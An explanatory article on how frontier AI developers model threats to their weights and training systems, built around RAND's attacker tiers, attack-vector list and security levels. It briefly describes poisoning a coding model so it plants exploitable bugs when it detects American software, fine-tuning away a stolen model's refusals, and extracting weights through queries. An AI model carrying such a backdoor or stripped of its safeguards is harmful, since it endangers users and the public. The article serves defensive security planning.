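# Threat modelling for AI developers: which attackers can steal model weights or compromise training systems

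## What attackers want from an AI developer, and what a threat model is

A threat model sets out what an organisation has to protect, who might attack it, and how. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, need one because their main product is a set of computer files that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make and almost nothing to copy. The best-known threat model for these companies is in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024). It sorts attackers into five tiers, from amateurs to the leading state agencies, and estimates what each tier could do.

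### Why model weights are worth stealing

The AI models behind ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are in effect very long calculations with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and a program adjusts the numbers a little at a time to improve the outputs. The final numbers are the model weights. They determine what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer.

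Frontier models are expensive to make. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. *The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts estimates from the research group Epoch AI up to July 2026, which show that the cost of the most expensive training run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. These figures leave out most of the cost of development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs that produced released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research.

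A thief who gets the finished weights skips all of that. By RAND's account, the thief then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the network before training begins, and the thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. In 2024 RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the $78 million spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

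The copy also comes without most of the developer's safeguards. When customers use a model over the internet, their requests go to the developer's servers, where the company can block them, log them or close the account. These controls don't apply to a thief who has the file. The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but the thief can remove that behaviour by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the possible uses of a model altered in this way. A developer cannot recall a leaked file. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

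The cost of training a model doesn't show how much a particular attacker would gain by stealing it. Banerjee doubts that anyone could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, since a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, though perhaps not if freely downloadable models are only a couple of months behind the best ones. Banerjee sees more value in an unreleased model that the developer uses internally. If such a model made AI research several times faster, a lagging country that stole it could speed up its own research by as much. By this reasoning, developers most need to guard the weights of their newest models, including some they have not announced.

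An attacker can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, one model is trained on the outputs of another to acquire some of its abilities, so the attacker only needs to query the target model and save its answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), three US security agencies accused six China-based AI firms in September 2026 of using large-scale distillation to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

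### Research secrets, data, code and machines

Some attackers want the methods for making models more than they want any one model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that extends the 2024 work, defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An attacker who had stolen the core of that technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have used it to improve every language model they trained afterwards.

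Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that a training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to follow it, except as something to sell. A well-equipped rival, however, could avoid a lot of research computing. If about nine-tenths of OpenAI's research computing went on something other than final runs, much of it on finding out what works, then a competitor who already knows the answers can skip part of that work. Denain and Wu checked whether two Chinese companies that follow the leaders spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs, as they should if they have less to find out. MiniMax did, at 22.6 percent against OpenAI's 9.6, but Z.ai's 12.3 percent was close to OpenAI's figure, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

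Banerjee expects stolen weights to reveal the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. Banerjee adds that an intruder who reached the weights has probably stolen many other secrets along the way.

Source code overlaps with algorithmic insights because it often contains them in usable form. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines, and a thief who has the code does not have to rebuild it from a description. Training data is less valuable to steal. The datasets are large (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed ten terabytes), but developers collect much of the data from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers, and a rival can often do the same without breaking in. The rival cannot buy the developer's method of selecting and cleaning the data, which is itself an algorithmic insight.

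The remaining target is the training infrastructure, meaning the chips, data centres, networks, code and data pipelines that a developer uses to train and test its models. An intruder who controls part of it can steal a copy of whatever passes through, and could also change what the model learns or halt the work.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists distinguish these harms using three terms. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) gives the standard definitions in *CIA Triad*. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see or disclose information. Integrity means that nobody improperly changes or destroys it. Availability means that people can access and use it promptly and reliably.

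In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) apply the terms to AI developers. Stealing model weights breaches confidentiality. As an example of an integrity breach, they imagine foreign agents corrupting a coding model's training data so that the model writes exploitable bugs only when it detects markers of American software. Flooding a data centre with traffic until its services fail is an attack on availability. They judge that the market protects availability well, because companies lose revenue and customers with every outage. They think confidentiality has received some attention, partly through RAND's 2024 report, but integrity has received far too little.

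A defence against one of these harms may not work against another. An attacker who steals a large model has to move terabytes of data out of the developer's systems, which gives the developer a chance to notice. Corrupting a model may only require placing some text on a public website that the developer later collects as training data, and encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this.

### Routes, chains and the people who can follow them

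The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes threat modelling as a form of risk assessment that models both attack and defence for a particular thing, such as a piece of data, a computer or a whole environment. Without a threat model, an organisation would follow general good practice, which may not fit its situation. *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, a NIST draft (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2016), offers threat modelling to organisations that do not want to rely on conventional "best practice" alone. When modelling threats to genomic data, NIST asks what we are working on, what could go wrong, what we are going to do about it, and whether we did a good job.

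The second question takes the most work, and two terms help with it. An attack vector is one distinct route by which an attacker gets closer to the target. A real operation usually needs several in sequence, which is called a chain of attack. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Question 2* illustrates this with a burglar who has several ways into a house. Some are short and some have many steps, and the way through the garage is complicated enough to need its own diagram.

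The best-known description of such a chain comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, drew on intrusions that the company's own response team observed between 2004 and 2010, and divided an intrusion into seven stages:

1. reconnaissance, in which the attacker picks and studies targets;
2. weaponisation, the preparation of a malicious file;
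3. delivery of that file to the victim;
4. exploitation, when the attacker's code first runs;
5. installation of something that keeps the way in open;
6. command and control, which lets the attacker steer from outside;
7. actions on objectives, such as copying data out.

The attacker has to get through every stage, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the attempt. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage, contrary to the usual view, but this holds only for a single attempt along a single chain. A persistent attacker changes one stage and tries again. In their own example, defenders blocked the intruders' delivery in December, but the intruders returned in March with a new delivery method that got past that defence, and only a block at another stage stopped them. An AI developer can also be attacked by more than one route, and a chain that starts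 with a bribed employee may skip the early stages.

A developer that can afford to close only one attack route this year should consider who could carry out each attack, as well as how much damage it could do. RAND's list of routes includes both planting a malicious portable device on the premises and a military takeover of the site. Someone ranking these by damage alone might well put the takeover first, even though it requires an army. RAND notes that a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a computer costs $180, and almost any visitor could leave one on a desk. A company whose main worry is criminals can therefore ignore the takeover and deal with the cable.

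### The RAND method in outline

RAND based its 2024 report on this pairing of attack routes with attackers. Its researchers reviewed the literature, interviewed 32 experts and worked in four steps.

*Securing AI Model Weights* first defines five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, based on the resources and abilities behind an attack. Attackers in each tier can do everything that those in the tier below can. The report then lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, ranging from unpatched software to extortion and armed break-ins. It includes only vectors that bring an attacker directly closer to the weights, even if the attacker would need to combine them with others to steal the weights.

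In the third step, the experts helped to score how feasible each vector was for each tier, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), across 190 combinations. The fourth step turned the scores into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which describes the protection needed to stop the matching tier. As a basic rule, a defence against a given vector belongs in the lowest level whose tier scores above 1 for that vector. If a vector scores 1 for the first three tiers and 2 for the fourth, the defence against it first appears in SL4. The scale is now widely used. For example, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, relays a *Financial Times* report that places both companies at or just below SL3.

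RAND considered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights (mimicry includes distillation), and gave two reasons. The first, set out above, is that weights combine the computing power, data and research that went into a model, and a thief can use them at once. The second is that a developer has a realistic chance of protecting them. Architectures are harder to protect because many employees need to know them and an engineer can memorise them. Training data is harder to protect because the developer often doesn't have exclusive control of it. Many employees use the weights, but few need to read the whole file, so the developer can put it behind software that lets people run the model without copying it.

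RAND also made two assumptions about the models. The first is that the files are very large, already terabytes in 2024, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to notice or prevent. A thief who does not need to run the model straight away can weaken this protection by compressing the weights much more than a developer would for everyday use. The second is that customers need the model online at almost any hour, so the developer cannot keep the weights only on a system with no outside connection. RAND had large language models and similar systems in mind, and expected most of its findings to hold for other advanced models with these two properties.

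RAND left out models whose weights do not need guarding, including any that a developer has already published. It acknowledged that architecture, training data and source code also need protection, but did not work out how to provide it. It did not cover integrity or availability either, so its list of 38 attack vectors does not include poisoning of training data. Nor did it address customers who misuse a model through its ordinary interface, what to do after a theft, or measures that only governments can take. Most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign government working in secret. RAND warned that a developer would have a significantly harder time in a country whose intelligence services are known to carry out cyber or physical operations on their own soil.

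## Five tiers of attacker

RAND's tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, place attackers on a single scale based on their number and skill, the time and money they spend, their existing infrastructure and any access to the developer they start with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced the definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Tier | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure | Prior access | Typical operations |
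|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | 1 person with limited professional expertise in information security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | None | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | 1 person, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | None | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority attacks |
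| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals, or an insider with far less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (far less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure (syndicates) | None for outsiders, significant for insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Not specified | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
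| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level, plus the same state resources | Developed over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The figures are upper limits, so an operation with 30 people and $3 million is too large for OC3 and belongs in OC4. RAND describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. The titles are only examples of who might fall into each tier, so the definition applies where the two conflict.

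The tiers rank operations, and one attacker can run operations in several of them. A skilled criminal group is working at OC1 when it launches attacks at random and at OC3 when it spends months on one company. An intelligence agency may attack one AI developer with a standard OC4 operation and another with an OC5 operation. A developer that fears a particular government therefore also has to judge how high a priority it is for that government.

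### What the numbers imply

The budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. The number of people is one in the first two tiers, then rises tenfold with each tier.

Much of OC4's advantage over OC3 must lie in things the state has already paid for or that no criminal can buy. For example, its officers can work from their own country without fear of arrest, and it can read messages as they cross networks it controls. The budget is too small to explain the whole advantage. A hundred people working for a year on $10 million have $100,000 each. Ten people in an OC3 syndicate have $1 million for "several months"; if that means six, they have $200,000 per person-year, twice as much. For a specialist in a rich country, $100,000 is roughly a salary, which leaves little for equipment, bribes or software flaws bought from others. The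 definition does not specify whether the budget has to cover wages, but even if it doesn't have to, OC4 has only ten times as much money as OC3.

The definitions also fit what little the public knows about national programmes. RAND estimates that the leading nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. At the OC4 ceiling, 100 operations would cost $1 billion and require 10,000 people. For comparison, RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and a remark by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers. According to a press report, the US carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, though many may have been much smaller than the OC4 ceiling.

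At $1 billion over four years, an OC5 operation is a much larger commitment, costing $250 million a year, or about 7 percent of that American budget. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations, so a single OC5 operation would use roughly a third to two-thirds of that. These figures all measure effort in people, which becomes a less useful measure as AI agents take over some of the work.

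### Why the price of one attack understates what states can do

Security specialists often use an attack's cost to judge whether it is realistic. RAND gives the example of a Chrome browser flaw that lets an attacker run code on someone else's computer and might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. That is far more than an OC2 attacker can afford and half of an OC3 attacker's budget.

RAND argues that this way of counting is misleading when the attacker is a state, because an intelligence agency routinely develops such tools and uses them many times. The relevant figure is the marginal cost, the extra money one more operation requires given everything the agency already has. If the agency uses the Chrome flaw in 20 operations before Google fixes it, the flaw costs $25,000 per operation. If it had already bought the flaw for another purpose, using it against an AI developer costs almost nothing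 extra. The same is true of its servers, trained recruiters and taps on telephone networks.

The OC budgets follow this logic, because they cover only spending on the specific operation. This means they can't be compared directly with the full price of every tool in an attack chain. A chain whose tools would cost $30 million in total is out of reach for an OC4 attacker only if that attacker would have to build most of it from scratch.

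Reusing a tool is risky, since each use gives a victim the chance to notice it and have the flaw it exploits fixed. The Defense Science Board's *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, a 2013 report from a committee that advises the US defence department, says that the most capable attackers use the simplest method that will work, hiding among ordinary attacks and keeping their best techniques out of sight. A developer that blocks the simple methods can therefore force even a state to expose a technique it would rather save. How much this deters a state depends on the chance of discovery, and RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups go undetected for years.

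### Insiders in OC3

Each tier includes the abilities of those below it, so a developer can assume that a defence that stops OC4 also stops the lower tiers. This assumption is easy to accept for outside attackers, because a hundred specialists backed by a state can do what ten criminals can.

The tiers are harder to apply to insiders. A disgruntled researcher with no hacking skills, infrastructure or budget would rank at or below OC1 on those measures, but may already have the access that an outside team would spend months trying to get, so no single tier fits.

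RAND places insiders in OC3 because it judges that a robust defence against them requires about the same investment as one against criminal syndicates, even though the measures overlap only in part. Reducing the number of employees who can reach the weights, for example, hinders both a dishonest employee and an outsider who has stolen an employee's password. Including insiders means that OC3 groups attackers by the investment needed to stop them, while the other tiers group attackers by their own resources.

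The grouping makes OC3 less precise than the other tiers. RAND's example of an insider is a senior member of the research team, but a temporary worker with very little access would get the same label. When experts later scored the feasibility of each attack, a tier's score reflected whichever member was best at that attack. The OC3 scores therefore describe a composite attacker, with an employee's access on some routes and a syndicate's tools on others. A real attacker would have both only if a syndicate recruited an employee, and the definitions do not make clear which tier that partnership would belong to.

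A company that can withstand OC2 may also overestimate its security. That tier includes lone professional hackers but not insiders, such as an unhappy engineer who steals the weights. RAND warns that insiders are among the biggest risks for a company protected only to that level.

The ranking also implies that an OC4 operation can do whatever an insider can. This is plausible as a general rule, because intelligence agencies have officers who recruit employees. But a particular recruitment attempt may fail or take more than a year, whereas an insider has access from the first day.

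### Tiers based on what attackers do with flaws

Governments and standards bodies were grading attackers long before RAND did. The Defense Science Board used six tiers, based mainly on how an attacker comes by the flaws it exploits:

- Tiers I and II use flaws that are already public. Tier I attackers run code that others wrote, and Tier II attackers can write their own.
- Tiers III and IV discover new flaws. Tier IV attackers work in larger, well-organised teams, either criminal or state.
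- Tiers V and VI create flaws in products that were otherwise well protected, for example by altering hardware before delivery. Tier VI adds spies, bribery and blackmail, and can run many such operations at once.

Its example of the top class is a Soviet operation that the Americans named GUNMAN. Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet agents got 16 modified IBM typewriters into the US embassy in Moscow and the mission in Leningrad. A replacement metal bar in each machine transmitted nearly every keystroke to a nearby listening post. The Americans learned of the operation only through a tip from another country's intelligence service. Even then, about 25 engineers from the National Security Agency, working six days a week with X-ray equipment, needed several months to find the modification.

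The Defense Science Board also attached dollar figures to its tiers, but they are not comparable with RAND's. They indicate what an attacker must invest to be able to operate at a given tier, which is billions of dollars for Tiers V and VI. RAND's OC budgets leave out this accumulated spending, so comparing the two scales directly could wrongly suggest that top-tier attacks had become cheaper since 2013.

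The committee acknowledged that states sometimes use criminal groups as proxies and give them better tools than the groups could develop themselves, which makes them hard to place in any set of tiers. On the RAND scale, such a group would have the staff of OC3 and some of the equipment of OC4. The 2013 scheme also leaves out employees who act alone, and mentions bribery and blackmail only as methods of Tier VI states.

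### Levels described in words

ISA/IEC 62443, a series of standards for the control systems that run factories and power grids, defines its security levels by the attackers they should withstand. These levels are abbreviated SL, as RAND's are, but belong to a different scale. According to PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, SL 1 protects against casual or accidental violations. SL 2 covers deliberate attackers with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low motivation. SL 3 covers attackers with sophisticated means, moderate resources and motivation, and specific knowledge of control systems. A white paper from ISAGCA, an industry alliance that promotes the standards, describes attackers at the top level as having "extended resources" and high motivation.

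Readers can interpret words like "moderate" differently. Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page of product documentation, gives cybercrime as the typical threat at SL 2, while OT Security Notes (2026), a set of course notes, puts organised crime at SL 3. The notes also put disgruntled employees at SL 2 with "script kiddies", amateurs who run other people's programs, whereas the RAND scale places the two groups two tiers apart. Head counts and budgets are crude measures of an attacker, but they make such disagreements easier to spot and settle.

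The standard is more flexible about defences. According to the IEC, one of the two bodies that develop it, each zone of a control system receives seven separate levels, one for each type of requirement, such as access control, integrity, confidentiality or availability. In a zone rated (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), the first 1 means that confidentiality matters little. A plant that expects a strong attacker can therefore still avoid paying for protection it does not need.

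### Adding up points

The Common Criteria are an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Their manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), separates the attacker's resources most fully. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add the scores to get its "attack potential".

| Factor | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find and carry out the attack | 0 (up to a day) | 19 (over six months) |
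| Expertise | 0 (layman) | 8 (experts in several fields) |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) | 11 (known to a few individuals) |
| Window of opportunity, or access needed | 0 (unlimited, or none needed) | 10 (a month or more, or at least 100 samples) |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) | 9 (several kinds made to order) |

An attack that totals 9 points or fewer needs only Basic potential. A total of 10 to 13 requires Enhanced-Basic potential, 14 to 19 requires Moderate, 20 to 24 requires High, and 25 or more is "Beyond High". Evaluators treat an attack as impossible and do not score it if it could never be carried out with the time or access available.

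The manual gives the example of a login number of four to six digits, with no repeated digits or runs such as 4567. In the worst case the user picks only four digits, which gives 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possibilities, or 5,026 without the 14 rising and falling runs. The terminal locks after six wrong attempts, but the count resets after five minutes, so an attacker can make five attempts every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs 2,513 attempts, which take about 42 hours.

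A layman can do this with standard equipment and no special knowledge, so three of the factors score 0. The attack takes more than a day but less than a week, which scores 1, and the manual assumes easy access, which also scores 1 in its table. The total should be 2, but the manual gives it as 1 and calls it below Basic, a category its own table does not contain. A strict evaluator could object that "easy" access means less than a day and raise the total to 5. All of these totals fall in the lowest band, and the product fails at every level of certification. The example shows that evaluators still have to use judgement when they assign points, and the Common Criteria warn that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies.

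For smartcards, evaluators follow a variant that scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) separates the two because repeating an attack may be much easier, for example once someone has published a script. It then adds the two scores, on the grounds that both phases make up the complete attack. The total suits a certifier who wants to know how hard a new attack would be. For a state that worked out the method years ago, only the points for repeating it still matter, as in the marginal-cost argument.

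### What a single scale gains and loses

Scoring an attack on separate factors helps show which attackers could carry it out, which a single grade hides. Two very different attacks can get the same total in the Common Criteria table. One needs a competent person with closely guarded knowledge of the system and about three weeks of access to it, and scores 4 for time, 3 for expertise, 11 for knowledge and 4 for access. The other needs experts in several fields, three months and specialised equipment, but works over the internet with public information, and scores 10 for time, 8 for expertise and 4 for equipment. Both total 22 points, which is rated High. A senior engineer inside the company could manage only the first attack, and a criminal syndicate only the second.

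The RAND scale has no such record for its attackers, so it works best for those whose resources rise together. It fits insiders and proxies poorly, and would also be a poor fit for a small government with full legal powers over a local data centre but only a few skilled hackers.

In return, the single scale makes the task manageable. Even with only five tiers, most of the experts RAND consulted commented on fewer than half of the attack vectors. Grading six resources separately, with five grades for each, would have produced 15,625 possible attackers for every vector. A single scale also gives companies and governments a common vocabulary. RAND wanted policymakers to match a model's capabilities to a required level of security, and a rule that a model must be safe from OC3 is far easier to write and discuss than one with six thresholds.

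Scoring the factors separately also leaves some problems unsolved. According to the Common Criteria, expertise or equipment can often replace time, so the five scores are not independent, and several flaws that look hard to exploit individually may be easier to exploit in combination. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, likewise says that existing methods barely cover attacks with several parts. Thefts of model weights are likely to be attacks of this kind.

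When an attacker still doesn't fit any tier, RAND leaves it to the user to choose the closest one and adjust from there. A developer worried about a junior contractor, for example, could start from OC3 for attacks that depend on a staff pass and from OC1 for those that depend on hacking skill.

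## How literature and interviews become a list of attack vectors

After defining the five tiers, RAND compiled its list of possible attacks. The rest of the method depends on this list, because if the researchers missed a way of stealing weights, the experts never scored it and nobody chose a defence with it in mind.

### Reading and interviews

The researchers read academic papers, reports by security companies, government documents and press articles, mainly to find evidence for their statements and put claims in context. They also drew on six existing frameworks for describing cyber risks, including a NIST taxonomy of attacks on machine learning and a Microsoft guide to how machine learning systems fail.

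The interviews were just as important, and RAND calls them a primary source. The 32 interviewees came from six groups:

| Group | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Government national security staff who specialise in information security | 6 |
| Prominent information security experts from industry | 6 |
| Senior information security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
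| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier AI organisations | 4 |
| Specialists in insider threats | 2 |

Eighteen experts agreed to have their names printed, but RAND does not say which group each belongs to.

The interviews were informal. Interviewers described the report's aims, then asked which attacks frontier model developers should address, which of these were specific to model weights, and which ones AI companies underestimated. They asked for public examples, especially of the more advanced or controversial attacks. They also asked about defences, controversial suggestions from earlier interviews, and whom RAND should talk to next. The wording varied, and interviewers sometimes skipped questions that did not suit a person's expertise.

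Open questions like these help find unusual attacks, since an expert can bring up something that nobody would have thought to put in a questionnaire. But when an expert didn't mention an attack such as bribery, RAND could not tell whether that person thought it unrealistic or just had other things to talk about. The researchers partly made up for this by later showing experts drafts of the list and inviting them to add or contest vectors.

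### Three ways to qualify

For each suggested vector, the researchers looked for evidence that attackers had used it successfully against real digital systems. They included it if any one of these conditions held:

- they found evidence of successful use in the real world;
- most of the experts who commented on it thought it was nascent but likely;
- several experts testified that real attacks had happened but that the evidence was not public.

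In a few cases, RAND had no direct evidence and gave analogous examples instead. The list covers only steps towards obtaining the weights, so RAND left out prompt injection (manipulating a model through the text it reads) except where the injection makes the model run code.

Most of the attack vectors on the list were included because there is evidence that attackers have used them. One example is exploiting software whose owner has not installed an available fix. Between 2015 and 2018, the criminals behind the SamSam ransomware broke into computers through flaws that researchers had identified between 2010 and 2012, and they had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018. SamSam's victims were not AI developers, and the criminals were not after model weights. The same is true of most of RAND's examples, which come from banks, retailers, government departments and software companies. These examples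 are a reasonable substitute for evidence from AI developers as long as AI developers use the same kinds of laptops, passwords and suppliers as everyone else.

RAND doesn't label its vectors by how they qualified, so readers have to guess from the evidence which ones met the other two conditions. It says that several AI-specific vectors were included because experts thought them nascent but likely. Model extraction, in which an outsider works out a model's weights from its answers to a large number of queries, is a good candidate. Researchers had used ordinary customer access to recover one part of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices, which are tables of numbers that link tokens to the model's internal calculations. RAND also cites an analogy from mobile phones, where attackers could recover a secret key by repeatedly querying an algorithm designed to prevent this. The experts'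 opinions on extracting a model's weights ranged from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". If the vector qualified by majority, most of those who commented must have been on the more worried side, but RAND doesn't report how many commented or how they split.

The attack most likely to be known only from testimony is probably the penetration of physical hardware security, which means extracting secrets from a device built to resist tampering. RAND describes several techniques, such as freezing memory chips so that they keep their contents for longer, or disrupting a transistor with a laser. It says that skilled state actors can do this but doesn't name any victims. A reader can't tell whether the experts knew of cases they weren't allowed to describe or the researchers relied on laboratory demonstrations.

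### Why RAND did not use MITRE's catalogues

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, had already published two well-known catalogues of attack techniques. ATT&CK covers computer intrusions in general, and ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems. Both sort techniques by "tactic", meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that point. For example, one tactic in *ATLAS* (2026) is "AI Model Access", in which the attacker tries to gain some level of access to a model.

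RAND says that both catalogues influenced its list, but that it didn't adopt their structure because it wanted to focus on the theft of model weights and avoid terminology that readers outside the security industry didn't need.

The first of these is the better reason. Much of ATT&CK covers supporting steps, such as avoiding detection, that help an attack succeed but don't in themselves bring an intruder closer to the weights. RAND's list includes extortion and armed break-ins, which a catalogue of computer intrusions has little reason to cover. The size of the catalogues would also have been a problem. ATLAS contained 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Scoring each of them for five tiers would have required 560 expert judgements instead of 190, before adding any of the physical and human attacks.

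The disadvantage is that RAND does not regularly update its list, whereas MITRE adds to its catalogues as new attacks appear. MITRE (2026) credits one project, Secure AI, with more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, many of them about AI agents. Security teams that already organise their work around ATT&CK also have to match its techniques to RAND's vectors themselves.

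Since September 2025, ATLAS data have included a "technique maturity" grade, which shows how much evidence there is that a technique works. "Feasible", for instance, means that someone has shown it to work in a research or academic setting. MITRE has also added a filter for this grade. A similar grade on RAND's list would help readers tell old software flaws, which criminals exploit all the time, from laser attacks on chips.

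### The nine categories

The 38 vectors are spread unevenly across the nine categories:

| Category | Vectors | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploits flaws in software to make a computer follow the attacker's commands |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Obtains passwords or keys that belong to real users |
| Undermining the access control system itself | 4 | Defeats the encryption or login system |
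| Bypassing the primary security system | 3 | Finds a way around it, such as a forgotten copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attack vectors | 5 | Exploits machine learning software or the model's own answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Listens in, or reaches systems with no outside connection |
| Unauthorised physical access to systems | 7 | Gets to the machines in person, by stealth or by force |
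| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Goes through suppliers of equipment, code or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Recruits, pressures or plants people |

RAND regards the first four categories, with 15 vectors, as digital cybersecurity. Another five vectors are specific to AI. The remaining 18, almost half of the list, involve things like wiretaps, suppliers, buildings and employees, so a security team made up only of software specialists will have little experience with many of them.

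RAND says it divided the vectors into categories mainly for readability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who kept the same nine categories in 2026, explain that some group attacks by target, some by method and some by the access required. As a result, some attacks fit in two categories. A manufacturer that secretly weakens the encryption in a product is undermining access control and also carrying out a supply chain attack. Flaws in machine learning software are listed under AI-specific vectors, although exploiting them is a way of running unauthorised code.

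The total also depends on how RAND divided attacks into vectors. It treats finding individual zero-days (software flaws unknown to the maker) and having access to large numbers of them as two vectors, because defences that hold against an attacker with two such flaws may fail against one with 50. Yet it counts social engineering (tricking people into helping) as one vector, although it describes mass emails and carefully targeted deception separately. Other researchers could easily have counted 35 or 45. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* reported that an earlier version of the study had identified approximately 40, and the final report gives the total as "approximately 38" in one place.

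MITRE has the same difficulty with ATT&CK. In April 2026 it split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026). This increased the number of tactics, but it doesn't mean that attackers had started doing anything new.

Counting the same attack twice does a developer little harm, since the defences have to stop it either way. It matters more for statistics, because a figure such as the share of vectors that a given tier can carry out depends heavily on how finely RAND divided the list.

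### How the 2026 study built its list

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published an extension of the 2024 study that covers algorithmic insights. They followed the same basic steps but collected opinions more systematically.

Twenty experts took part. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed in their own time. Two weeks before the workshop, participants received a worksheet that introduced the main definitions and asked them to rate attack vectors and defences. The discussions followed the Chatham House rule, which allows participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The researchers also held eight interviews of 45 minutes each, using a standard set of questions.

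The researchers then coded their notes and the interview transcripts, labelling passages by subject, such as the type of attack, the tier of attacker or the reason for concern. This let them compare what different people had said about the same subject. One label marked places where a participant's background or motivation seemed to explain why an issue mattered to them. This is a useful check because specialists may well overrate the attacks they know best.

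To decide what counted as a separate vector, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a test with five parts. They asked whether the vector:

1. directly helps an attacker to access or learn an insight;
2. is feasible, or has evidence to support it;
3. requires different security measures from other vectors;
4. differs from the vectors in the 2024 report, or needs modification to apply to insights;
5. is one that security professionals can clearly tell apart from the rest.

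Shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person, shows how this works. An onlooker can learn a short piece of code or a diagram directly. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies, 91 percent of attempts to capture sensitive information by looking succeeded. The defences, such as privacy filters on screens, differ from those against hacking. Professionals can also readily distinguish shoulder surfing from other vectors, such as filming through a window with a long lens. The 2024 list reasonably omitted it, since nobody can copy terabytes of weights by looking at a monitor.

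The requirement for different security measures is a clear improvement on 2024, because it gives a basis for deciding whether two attacks count as one vector or two. The standard of evidence is looser, though. In 2024, an attack that nobody had yet carried out needed the support of most of the experts who commented, whereas in 2026 it only had to be feasible. The researchers probably applied the comparison with 2024 only to possible additions, since their appendix describes some of the older vectors, such as stealing a secret that a security protocol depends on, as equally relevant to insights without any modification.

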